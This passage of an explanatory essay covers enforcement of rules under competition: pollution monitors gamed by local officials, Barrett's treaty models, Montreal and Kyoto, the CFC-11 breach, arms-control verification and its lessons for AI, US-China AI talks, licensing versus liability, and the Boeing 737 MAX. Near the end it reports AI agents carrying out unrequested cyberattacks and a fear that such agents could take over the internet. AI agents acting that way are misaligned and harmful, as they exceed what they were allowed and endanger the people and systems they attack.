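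No natural process follows a six-day cycle, but Zou also checked for other explanations. The gap didn't appear around monitors that ran every day, or around monitors for chemicals that had no legal limit. At 490 sites where the monitor eventually closed, the gap averaged 2.1% while the monitor was running and disappeared afterwards, though the official calendar continued. Pollution rose on the former monitoring days and hardly changed on the others. This suggests that people had been holding emissions down on monitoring days without shifting much pollution to other days.

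The gap was small on average but larger when the stakes were high. It was over 7% after a month in which a county's pollution had exceeded the annual limit, and almost zero after clean months. The EPA penalises whole counties, so a single factory has little reason to act alone, and Zou found signs that local governments were involved. On days when the monitors were on, cities were 10% more likely to issue public warnings urging people to drive less and save energy. The increase accounts for only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings in the data, so the warnings can't fully explain the gap.

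Measuring every third day cut the gap to less than 0.3%, too small to distinguish from zero. Daily monitoring costs about $41,000 a year per site, compared with $21,000 for one day in six, so the one-in-six schedule saved a total of about $12 million a year nationwide.

Local officials sometimes control the instruments that measure pollution. Mu, Rubin and Zou found in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* that one monitor in Jersey City took 33% fewer samples on days with a pollution alert. They tested over 1,300 others and found clusters with similar patterns in 14 metropolitan areas. In China, outside firms run the monitoring stations, but a city can also hire those firms for other work. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (2026) reports that air pollution drops around the time a city signs such a contract. Pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat had a similar conflict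 of interest, because the plants they inspected chose and paid them.

### Does dirty production move abroad?

A firm can also escape a strict law by producing elsewhere. Economists call countries that attract industry through lax rules pollution havens, and the evidence for them is mixed. In *US Environmental Regulation and FDI* (2010), Rema Hanna followed American multinationals from 1966 to 1999 and found that the Clean Air Act led regulated firms to increase their foreign output by about 9%. But the most heavily regulated firms did not favour developing countries, where one would expect the laxest rules.

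Joseph Shapiro and Reed Walker, in *Why Is Pollution from US Manufacturing Declining?* (2018), found that air pollution from American factories fell by about 60% between 1990 and 2008 while output grew. Most of the fall came from making the same kinds of product more cleanly, not from a shift in the mix of products, which would have changed if dirty industries had left the country. Some production moved abroad, but not nearly enough to account for the cleaner air.

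The fear of losing industry can weaken a law even where few firms would relocate. Scott Barrett's *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008) recounts that the European Community proposed a carbon and energy tax in 1992 on condition that other rich countries adopted the same one, and dropped the plan when they refused. It adds that when the United States stayed out of the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, Canada and Japan worried about leakage (emissions shifting to countries without limits) and insisted on generous credit for carbon absorbed by their forests before they would ratify.

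### Why so few countries sign

A treaty has to be self-enforcing, since states are free to stay out. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett 1998) models how many will join. Suppose there are ten identical countries, and cutting pollution costs a country 2.5 but brings a benefit of 1 to each of the ten, itself included. A country that cuts alone loses 1.5, so none does. If all ten cut, each gains 10 − 2.5 = 7.5, for a total of 75.

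Suppose the members of a treaty decide together whether to cut pollution, while each outsider acts in its own interest. Two members would get 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 each by cutting, so they would not cut. Three would get 0.5 each, so they would. None of the three wants to leave, because the other two would then stop cutting and the leaver would get 0. A fourth country gets 3 by staying out and only 4 − 2.5 = 1.5 by joining, so it stays out. The treaty therefore has three members, the smallest whole number above the cost divided by the benefit. The members get 0.5 each and the seven free riders get 3 each, for a total of 22.5 out of a possible 75.

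Changing the cost gives a discouraging pattern:

| Cost of cutting | Countries that sign | Total gain | Possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 17 | 85 |
| 2.5 | 3 | 22.5 | 75 |
| 5.5 | 6 | 27 | 45 |
| 9.5 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

All countries join a pollution agreement only when there is hardly anything to gain from it. When cutting pollution is cheap, a couple of countries will do it without the others, so the rest have no reason to help.

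Repeated dealings don't solve this in Barrett's model, because a threatened punishment only works if the other countries would want to carry it out. Suppose all ten countries have been cutting and one cheats for a year. The treaty requires the other nine to pollute for the next year while the cheat makes amends by cutting. Each of the nine would get 1 that year from punishing but 7.5 from forgiving the cheat and carrying on, so they would forgive, and the cheat knows this. With only three countries, punishing brings 1 and forgiving 0.5, so the threat is believable and the limit is again three. The five firms' yearly pact, which relied on a threat to skip the safety step forever, fails too, because after a defection all five would gain by agreeing to start again.

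A trade penalty, by contrast, can hurt outsiders without anybody having to pollute. Joining leaves a country 1.5 worse off on balance, so if outsiders lose more than that in trade, all ten join and collect the full 75. The size of the penalty may depend on how many countries impose it. If each member's refusal to trade takes 0.3 from an outsider, five members can impose a penalty of only 1.5, which is not quite enough, while six can impose 1.8. Countries therefore stay out when there are fewer than six members and join once there are six, as in an assurance game. For this reason, *The strategy of trade sanctions in international environmental agreements* (Barrett, 1997) combines the penalty with a clause that brings the treaty into force only once enough countries have ratified it.

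Members also lose trade when they impose such a penalty, so they may prefer not to. The model also leaves out that countries differ in size, wealth and exposure to the damage, and that they can pay each other to join.

### Montreal and Kyoto

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 bans chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited greenhouse gases. Barrett's 2008 article compares them:

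| | Montreal | Kyoto |
|---|---|---|
| Who must cut | All countries, with more time for poorer ones | Industrialised countries |
| For how long | Permanently | 2008 to 2012 |
| Cost of staying out | No trade with members in the chemicals or in products that contain them | None |
| Help for poorer countries | A fund that pays their costs of compliance | Credits for individual projects |

Nearly every country joined Montreal, and by 2008 its members had never needed to impose the trade ban. The threat was believable because production could have moved to countries outside the treaty without a ban, so members had their own reason to impose one. Rich countries had paid $2.27 billion into the fund by July 2007. The threat of a ban made staying out expensive and the fund lowered the cost of joining, which addressed the two problems in the model. Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman (2022), in *Strengthening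 International Environmental Agreements through Trade Policy*, found that countries ratified Montreal's later amendments faster when they were opening up to trade. This fits the idea that access to trade matters, but it is only a correlation.

Kyoto's penalty had almost the opposite design. A country that exceeded its limit had to make up the excess in the next period, plus 30%. But its limit for that period required its consent, so it could demand a generous one or refuse to take part. Canada had promised to cut its emissions to 6% below the 1990 level. In 2005 they were 25% above it, and in December 2011 Canada announced that it would withdraw. Other members could suspend an offender's right to trade permits, but that would have moved the permit price and hurt some countries that had complied.

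Barrett contrasts this with a dispute at the World Trade Organization. In 2003 the United States dropped illegal tariffs on steel when the European Union was about to retaliate with tariffs on American goods, including citrus fruit from Florida. The European Union, as the injured party, chose the punishment and had an interest in carrying it out.

Treaty design explains only part of the difference, because ozone was also an easier problem. The damage from CFCs, mainly deaths from skin cancer, was so large compared with the cost of replacing them that Barrett thinks every industrial country would have wanted a ban even if no other country had one, so those countries were hardly in a trap. The firms that made CFCs were also the best placed to make the substitutes, so the treaty gave them a new market to replace the one it closed. Greenhouse gases come from almost everything an economy does,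 and in the 1990s there was no comparable replacement for coal and oil.

Montreal's trade ban would be hard to copy for the same reason. A customs officer can check whether a refrigerator contains CFCs, but it is much harder to calculate how much carbon a factory released to make it, and two identical refrigerators may have quite different totals. Montreal's negotiators considered banning products made with CFCs but not containing them, and experts told them this was not feasible. Barrett also fears that broad trade penalties for climate policy would look illegitimate to poorer countries and start a trade war.

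### The return of CFC-11

The most serious known breach of the Montreal Protocol involved CFC-11, a chemical used to make insulating foam. Countries had reported almost no production since 2006, and the treaty required it to end everywhere by 2010. Old foam still leaks the gas, so scientists expected the amount in the air to fall faster over time.

Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, found that the decline in atmospheric CFC-11 had slowed by about half after 2012. They calculated from measurements at remote stations that emissions had risen from about 54,000 to 67,000 tonnes a year. The increase of 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes a year suggested unreported new production.

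The researchers first had to rule out other causes. Changes in high-altitude winds can alter how fast CFC-11 breaks down, and simulations suggested they might account for up to half of the apparent increase. But winds could not explain why the difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown by 50%, which pointed to a new source in the north. Leaks from old foam could explain the increase only if they had sped up implausibly. At Mauna Loa in Hawaii, the autumn air had begun to carry CFC-11 together with other industrial gases, and the researchers traced that air back to eastern Asia.

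In July 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that eighteen Chinese companies had admitted using CFC-11 to make foam. In 2019 the atmospheric scientist Matt Rigby and colleagues used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40% to 60% of the global increase in emissions to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Chinese authorities inspected foam makers and closed illegal production sites. By 2019 global emissions had fallen to about 52,000 tonnes a year, roughly the level before the increase. The other members of the Montreal Protocol had not used trade penalties.

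People disagreed about how much the breach mattered. EFCTC, a European association of fluorocarbon producers, pointed out that the new emissions added only about 1% to the chlorine in the stratosphere. Montzka and colleagues calculated that they had slowed the decline in chlorine in the lower atmosphere by about 22%. Both figures can be right, since the first compares the emissions with all the chlorine in the stratosphere and the second with the yearly decline. The extra emissions were less than 4% of the late-1980s peak of about 350,000 tonnes a year. By that measure, the Montreal Protocol still worked very well, although the case shows that a ban can fail locally even when every government has signed it.

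### What made success possible

Pollution leaves physical evidence that nobody can fully control. Independent measurements exposed the problem in all three cases: portable instruments for Volkswagen, which had passed the official test; a satellite for local governments, which behaved better on official monitoring dates; and a mountain observatory in the Pacific for CFC-11, which countries reported barely producing. A rule against something that leaves no such trace would depend much more on what the regulated parties choose to report.

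It also helps to know where the pollution comes from. The sulphur dioxide market covered a few thousand generating units, and the EPA could identify each one and measure its emissions. Small foam factories were much harder to find, even after scientists knew that someone was making CFC-11.

Affordable substitutes reduce the gain from defecting, which makes every other part of the system easier to run. Cheap low-sulphur coal did this for American power stations, as did new refrigerants for CFC makers. Some temptation to defect remains, as the foam makers showed.

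The competition in the most successful cases was also slow. In 1990 American electric utilities sold power at prices that regulators based on their costs, so they could expect to recover much of the cleanup cost from customers. A coal plant lasts 40 or 50 years and cannot move to a laxer country. Carmakers face tougher competition, and one of them, Volkswagen, cheated. The harm was gradual too, which gave regulators time. Stopping the Volkswagen and CFC-11 offences was still worthwhile even though about six years passed between the first Volkswagen diesels with cheating software and the company's confession, and about as long between the rise in CFC-11 emissions and its publication.

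## Arms control treaties

An arms race between states is a multipolar trap with no higher government to end it. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) put the world's military spending in 2016 at $2.7 trillion, about 2.2% of global output, and ask why rivals so seldom agree to spend less.

### How a treaty can hold without a court

An arms treaty usually limits something outsiders can count, such as warships or missile launchers. Each side declares what it has and where, which gives the other side a list to check. Inspectors, satellites and spies then look for anything that doesn't match. If one side cheats, the other can leave, usually with three to six months' notice, and start building again.

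The threat to rearm if a rival cheats is more believable than the threats in Barrett's pollution model. Polluting to punish a cheater also harms the country that does it, so that country would rather forgive. But a country whose rival has secretly built missiles will probably want more missiles of its own anyway. The threat still fails if the cheater can win a decisive advantage before the other side catches up. A battleship took three or four years to build, which gave a rival time to notice and respond.

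States may want different things from an arms control treaty. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes the aims of disarmament, stability and advantage, and argues that the Nixon administration pursued all three when it negotiated the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. A state may therefore suspect that a rival's proposal is meant to lock in the rival's lead.

### Why inspection can be dangerous

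Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control treaties are rare partly because inspections can expose a state's military weaknesses. A visit that shows a base has no banned missiles may also show how to attack it. Fear of cheating can't fully explain the rarity, in their view, because a state can always prove its compliance by letting inspectors in. Inspection has to be open enough to catch cheating, but not so open that the inspecting side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the treaty.

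A simplified example with invented numbers shows how these requirements can conflict. Suppose a state is 20 better off under a treaty than without one. Each year, a secret weapons programme costs it 1 and has a 10% chance of success, which would leave it 100 better off than having no treaty. If the programme fails and the rival detects it, the treaty ends. Under these assumptions, the state complies if the chance of detection is at least 39%. If the chance of success is 20%, the chance of detection must be at least 94%.

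Suppose that any inspections able to catch more than 70% of cheating would reveal so much about the inspected side that its rival would prefer to attack. A treaty could still work for the slower programme if inspections caught between 39% and 70% of cheating, but no detection rate would work for the faster one, so the two sides would go without a treaty that would have benefited both.

In the model, a treaty would always be possible if inspection gave away nothing of military value, however fast or decisive the weapon. Both sides could then allow perfect inspection, so a rival would see a breach at once and could respond as well as it could have without a treaty. Meanwhile, both sides would save the cost of arming.

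Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is Coe and Vaynman's clearest case of the two requirements conflicting. Iraq had suspended its chemical, biological and nuclear programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The United States was trying to help Saddam Hussein's opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had placed agents on inspection teams. Saddam's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The office that had concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. In captured recordings, Iraqi officials discuss the danger inspections posed to the regime. American officials mostly took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq had something to hide.

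Coe and Vaynman conclude that the 2003 war would not have happened without this conflict. That is hard to know, because removing Saddam had been official American policy since 1998, and even perfect inspections might not have satisfied the US government. Their wider evidence, from arms races that account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries, has a similar weakness. They judge how dangerous inspection was largely from what officials said at the time, and an official who dislikes a treaty for other reasons can always cite the need for secrecy.

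### The Washington Naval Treaty

In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit the total tonnage of their battleships in the ratio 5:5:3:1.75:1.75. They also agreed to cap each new battleship at 35,000 tons and, with a few exceptions, to stop building them for ten years. The treaty had no inspectors, but battleships were huge and took years to build in open shipyards, so the governments expected spies and newspapers to report any that broke the rules.

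The same governments failed to limit armies and air forces, which were much harder to monitor. An aircraft factory could switch from airliners to bombers, and conscription gave a country a reserve of trained men. Inspectors could have checked compliance, as they had in Germany after the First World War, and France insisted on inspections. Britain refused because inspectors might reveal that its stocks of war material were dangerously low, and France might then stop believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

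The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons but not the number of cruisers, so naval competition shifted to building cruisers of that size. A conference in 1927 failed to agree on a cap. The London treaty of 1930 capped the cruiser fleets of the United States, Britain and Japan, but France and Italy did not accept that part of the treaty. Some ships also exceeded the size limit, including Italian cruisers of more than 11,000 tons. The British Admiralty had thought such small breaches tolerable because large ones would be obvious.

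In December 1934 Japan, which resented its smaller share, gave notice that it would leave, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. The next year Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of over 60,000 tons. It was built behind screens, and American intelligence underestimated its size for years. Espionage was evidently better at detecting ships than at measuring those their builders wanted to hide. Coe and Vaynman still count the naval treaties as a partial success, because they held down spending on large warships for more than a decade.

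### Biological and chemical weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans a whole class of weapon but provides for no routine inspection. A state that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Soon after signing, the Soviet Union set up Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug maker, as part of a secret weapons programme. By some estimates, the programme employed about 60,000 people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed tainted meat. A scientist who defected in 1989 revealed the scale of the work, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted it in 1992.

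In Coe and Vaynman's theory, a treaty without inspections works only where outsiders can detect cheating for themselves. This fits the Biological Weapons Convention's failure to stop the Soviet weapons programme, since outsiders couldn't see into Soviet laboratories. The theory doesn't explain why the United States signed. One likely reason is that it had already given up its own biological weapons in 1969, partly because it thought they had little military use, so signing required little change. The convention still has no inspection system. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft of one, arguing that it would miss cheats while exposing secrets of American biodefence and drug companies.

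Under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, members declare their stockpiles and relevant factories, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) check the declarations and watch the stockpiles being destroyed. To protect secrets, the inspected country may cover equipment or restrict access to part of a site. By July 2023, members had destroyed all the declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes. A member can also demand a surprise inspection of any site in another member's territory, but no member did so in the convention's first 25 years.

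Inspectors are much better at confirming a declaration than at finding what it leaves out. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, when the United States was threatening air strikes after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries removed and destroyed. This greatly reduced Syria's stockpile, but it kept enough to go on killing people. OPCW investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin in 2017 and chlorine in 2018, and that the chlorine killed 43 people in the town of Douma. Russia used its veto to protect Syria in the Security Council. After the government fell in December 2024, the OPCW estimated that more than 100 sites might have been involved in the chemical weapons programme, far more than Syria had declared.

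### The INF Treaty

Cold War negotiators first limited weapons they could count in satellite photographs. According to Coe and Vaynman, talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded in 1972 because satellite photography had improved. The 1972 agreement capped launchers, and both sides then put more warheads on each missile, much as navies had turned to cruisers after the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty limited battleships.

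Medium-range missiles on trucks were harder to watch because they could move at night. When the United States and the Soviet Union began negotiating over them in the early 1980s, the Americans proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviet side refused, and American officials eventually realised they couldn't accept the proposal either, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology and radar.

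Two changes made possible the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. First, the Americans devised a narrower inspection system, which included a sensor at the gate of a missile factory that could detect banned missiles without revealing the design of permitted ones. Second, Soviet leaders concluded that their generals were mainly hiding waste and incompetence, so inspections might embarrass them but would not reveal anything militarily useful. By 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 of the banned missiles.

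Inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty ended in 2001, as scheduled. Russia later developed a new cruise missile. According to American intelligence, Russia tested it over long distances from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for sea-based missiles, and over short distances from a mobile one. American intelligence concluded that these tests together let Russia develop a missile that could fly a banned distance from a mobile launcher. The United States publicly accused Russia of a breach in 2014 but withdrew from the treaty only in 2019. Russia denied the charge and said that American missile-defence launchers in Romania broke the treaty.

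The American think tank NIPP (2026), which is sceptical of arms control, argues that the US government usually hesitates to act on breaches because it wants to protect negotiations. The five-year delay fits this argument. The United States also left because China, a growing rival, had never joined and was free to build the missiles that the treaty banned. Most of China's land-based missiles were in the banned range.

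### New START

New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each side could make 18 inspections a year. The host could cover the warheads on a missile so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design.

The United States and Russia extended New START for five years in 2021. CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* notes that the treaty left out short-range nuclear weapons and some of Russia's new types. Inspections had stopped during the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation in the treaty's inspections and data exchange. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* recounts that the INF Treaty and two others, on military flights and on conventional forces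 in Europe, were already gone by then. Russia said it would keep to New START's numerical limits, but satellites can't easily count the warheads inside a missile, so the United States had to rely on less certain estimates.

New START expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor, which left the two largest nuclear arsenals without agreed limits for the first time in decades. Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same. Donald Trump chose not to extend the treaty and called for a new and better one. Russia's foreign minister then said Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. This arrangement could work for a while as a self-enforcing agreement, but each side would have to judge the other's compliance without inspectors. The treaty's decline had little to do with its design, since Russia stopped cooperating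 because of the war in Ukraine.

### Is AI like a missile?

Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit than cyberweapons of similar power, because warships are large and look nothing like civilian ships. By that test, AI is a difficult case:

| | Long-range missiles | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| What outsiders can count | Launchers, and warheads if inspectors can visit | Large data centres and advanced chips, but not capability itself |
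| Civilian use | Little, apart from space rockets | Most of the market |
| What inspection may give away | Weak points of bases, weapon designs | Model weights and training methods |
| When a breach pays off | After years of building | Possibly within months |

A limit on AI training would probably have to cover compute, because data centres are large and need a lot of electricity, which makes them hard to hide. But compute is only an indirect measure of capability. If a treaty capped the size of training runs, developers would work harder on improving algorithms, which might make the cap less effective every year. Tonnage was also an imperfect measure of a battleship's power, but navies had no comparable way to double that power through software.

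*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) classifies technologies by how easily outsiders can tell civilian from military use, and by how deeply the technology is embedded in the economy and the armed forces. When the uses look alike, inspectors need more access, and when the technology is widely embedded, that access exposes more secrets. AI has both problems. The same model may help a company find flaws in its own software and help an army find flaws in an enemy's.

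Anyone who copies an AI model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, has the model, whereas inspectors who study a missile would still have to build one. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper, that China cannot accept outside access to confidential weights and training processes. They think the United States has no incentive to bind its industry by treaty when it can regulate at home. The conflict between transparency and security may therefore be sharper for AI than for most weapons, unless inspectors can confirm compliance without seeing the weights, just as the INF sensor let them check missiles without revealing their designs.

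Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because one extra weapon matters less. With AI, how quickly cheating gives an advantage depends on how the technology develops. A small breach of an agreement might matter little if progress is steady, but if AI systems can design better successors, a few months of secret work could grow into a large lead.

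### What states have agreed about AI

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision, at the UN in Geneva for 13 years. On 21 November 2026 they agreed to start developing rules, The Science Diplomat reported that month. Experts have two years to write a text, which may or may not be legally binding. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the lack of a treaty mandate to American and Russian opposition. The talks work by consensus, so a few states can block what most want. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). A majority could write a treaty elsewhere, but if the leading military powers stayed out, it would not bind the states it most needs to cover.

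The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other and to hold a regular dialogue on risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments in nearly the same words, except that the White House calls AI "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's term. The two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) contrasts Trump's repeated dismissal of the idea that AI threatens humanity with Xi Jinping's remark that it must develop under human control.

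A crisis communication channel could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, though it doesn't limit weapons. The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 had a similar purpose. Such channels help only if both sides use them. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

Proposals go much further. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) makes coordination with authoritarian governments the third step of a plan to slow AI development, after outside evaluators inside companies and common rules among democracies. The possible agreements, from least to most ambitious, are narrow bans, shared testing, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and a full pause.

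The arms treaties suggest that more ambitious agreements are not always harder to check. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Outsiders can't easily check this commitment, which is close to a narrow ban, but governments have little reason to break it. Shared testing reveals how capable a model is, so the risk of sharing depends on how much access the testers get. A speed limit may be the hardest of the four to verify, because inspectors would have to tell permitted research from forbidden research inside a working laboratory. Breaches of a full pause would be easier to recognise, because any large training run would be one. But the temptation to cheat would be greater, and every serious competitor would have to take part.

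Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) have drafted an agreement under which the United States and China would lead a group of countries in limiting the size of AI training runs and restricting dangerous research, while today's safe applications stayed available. Verification is central to the draft because the parties don't trust each other. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, and wants coordination with China while the United States keeps its export controls.

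Beijing might well see that combination as an attempt to preserve an American lead. Chinese observers have already looked for commercial motives. When Anthropic, Amodei's company, called in June 2026 for laboratories to slow down or pause, Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that the company had reportedly filed to go public only days before.

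### Waiting for a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues think that rapid progress may become possible only after an AI disaster makes inaction unacceptable. They cite the Chernobyl accident of 1986 and the financial crisis of 2007–08, which led to international rules on nuclear safety and new rules for banks, respectively. A crisis shortens the time for decisions and weakens those who would normally block them. Wilkinson and colleagues don't recommend waiting for a crisis without preparing, since governments would then write bad rules in a hurry, and they describe the response to COVID-19 as disjointed.

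The history of arms control gives mixed support to the view that crises make governments readier to reach agreements. The hotline and the partial ban on nuclear tests both came in 1963, within a year of the Cuban missile crisis. But Weisiger, in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, doubts that the Cold War's false alarms and technical failures did much to make governments readier for arms control. He adds that a nuclear crisis in South Asia would create a motive for an agreement, but that small arsenals would make it harder to combine inspection with security. An AI disaster could likewise create a motive for an agreement without making it any safer to show a rival one's model weights.

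Vaynman argues in a 2026 book, summarised in New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, that uncertainty after a change of leader or during social unrest can also make arms control possible. The INF Treaty is a plausible example, since Mikhail Gorbachev came to power between the failed talks and the successful ones. In *An easy coordination problem?*, Katja Grace (2026) doubts that coordination on AI is as hard as people suppose, and asks why Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Amodei, who all say that AI poses a huge risk, can't simply agree among themselves. That is a fair challenge to those four, though an agreement between them would not bind China.

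The strongest reason not to wait for a crisis is that it would have to be bad enough to move governments but mild enough to leave time to act. In the summer of 2026, in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a group of AI agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. Amodei understands why people dismissed the incident, since nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but he fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over the entire internet. The US-China channel came about a month after the evaluator METR published its investigation of the incident, but the two governments did not agree on any limits on AI itself.

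Preparation helps whichever view is right. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend drafting treaties in advance, agreeing on unacceptable risks and giving public AI safety institutes a formal role in emergencies. After the Chernobyl accident, governments adopted conventions on early warning and mutual assistance in only five months, partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had already published guidelines on both subjects.

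## Licensing before release and liability after harm

A government has two main ways to make firms within its borders take care. Under licensing, nobody may sell a product until an agency has approved it. Under liability, a firm needs no permission but must pay for the harm it causes.

### When each works better

The standard comparison is *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), by the economist Steven Shavell. Liability has the advantage when a firm knows more than the regulator about its risks and the cost of reducing them, because a firm that expects to pay damages has a reason to use what it knows. It is also cheaper to run, since courts deal only with the accidents that happen, while a regulator has to check careful and careless firms alike. Regulation has the advantage when the harm could exceed everything the firm owns, or when victims are unlikely to win a lawsuit,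 for example because an illness appears decades later or nobody can tell whose product caused it.

Suppose a company with $1 billion in assets plans a product that has a 5% chance of causing $10 billion of harm. A $200 million safety measure would cut the chance to 1%, preventing $400 million of harm on average (4% of $10 billion), twice what it costs. But the company can't lose more than it owns, so the measure would save it only about $40 million on average (4% of $1 billion), and it decides not to buy it. Under liability alone, the company would pay for the measure only if it had at least $5 billion to lose, or more if the measure also let a rival reach the market first. A regulator that withholds approval until the measure is in place doesn't have to rely on the company's ability to pay for the harm afterwards.

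Firms can also limit what they would lose in a lawsuit by holding few assets. Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins estimated in 1990 that the wish to escape liability for slow-acting hazards had raised the number of small American corporations by about 20% between 1967 and 1980. This is a form of leakage, in which dangerous work moves to firms that can't pay for the harm they cause. Compulsory insurance can partly solve this problem.

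Shavell favoured using both regulation and liability for most serious risks. He also argued that obeying the rules shouldn't automatically protect a firm from lawsuits, because then no firm would do more than the rules require.

### How a licence works

Drugs and airliners have the most developed licensing systems. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) licenses drugs and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses airliners.

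| | New drug | New airliner |
|---|---|---|
| Who applies | The drug company | The manufacturer |
| Evidence | Animal tests, then three phases of trials on people | Analyses, ground tests and test flights for each safety rule |
| Who decides | FDA staff, sometimes after advice from outside experts | FAA staff, and company employees who act for the FAA |
| After approval | The FDA can demand warnings or new studies, or withdraw the drug | The FAA can order repairs or ground the fleet |

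A drug company needs the FDA's permission even to begin testing on people, and the agency has 30 days to object. Early trials mainly test for side effects in a few dozen volunteers, and the last ones usually compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. The company then submits its data, and FDA reviewers redo much of the analysis. They aim to decide on a standard application about ten months after accepting it. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei says the whole process typically takes seven to eight years in both the United States and Europe.

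An aircraft maker first agrees with the FAA which rules apply, then shows that the design meets each one. For a new version of an approved aircraft, the maker mostly has to show only that the changes meet the rules, which saves years.

Licensing makes violations much easier to detect, because it is simpler to prove that a company sold an unapproved drug than that it tested one carelessly. It also forces companies to reveal results they would rather not disclose. Erick Turner and colleagues (2008) examined 74 antidepressant trials that drug companies had registered with the FDA. Of the trials published in medical journals, 94% appeared positive. The FDA, which had seen all 74, considered only 51% positive.

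### The Boeing 737 MAX

In December 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its best-selling airliner with engines that burned about 15% less fuel. Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft. But in July 2011 American Airlines, until then a loyal Boeing customer, ordered 260 aircraft from Airbus, and within weeks Boeing decided to put new engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s. An updated 737 would be ready years sooner than a new aircraft, and airlines could use their 737 pilots with little extra training. Boeing promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed simulator training.

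The new engines were larger and sat further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. To counter this, Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down. It relied on one sensor at a time, so a single faulty reading could set it off. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed pilots would react in about four seconds. In 2013 employees agreed to describe MCAS outside the company as part of an existing system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and training.

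Boeing did much of the certification itself. The FAA had long let manufacturers' employees approve designs on its behalf, and about 1,500 people at Boeing did so under the supervision of some 45 FAA staff. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA at first delegated 28 of the project's 87 certification plans to Boeing, and eventually 79 of 91. Of the employees in this role who responded to a 2016 company survey, 39% said they had felt undue pressure.

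That year Boeing made MCAS about four times as powerful so that it would also work at low speed. Key FAA officials didn't learn of the change. They agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, apparently believing it would hardly ever operate. The FAA approved the aircraft in March 2017.

In October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia after a faulty sensor repeatedly triggered MCAS, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA reminded pilots of the procedure for a runaway stabiliser. Its analysis suggested that without a fix the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but the agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in a similar way, killing 157 people. China grounded the MAX the next day, and the FAA followed two days later, after most other regulators.

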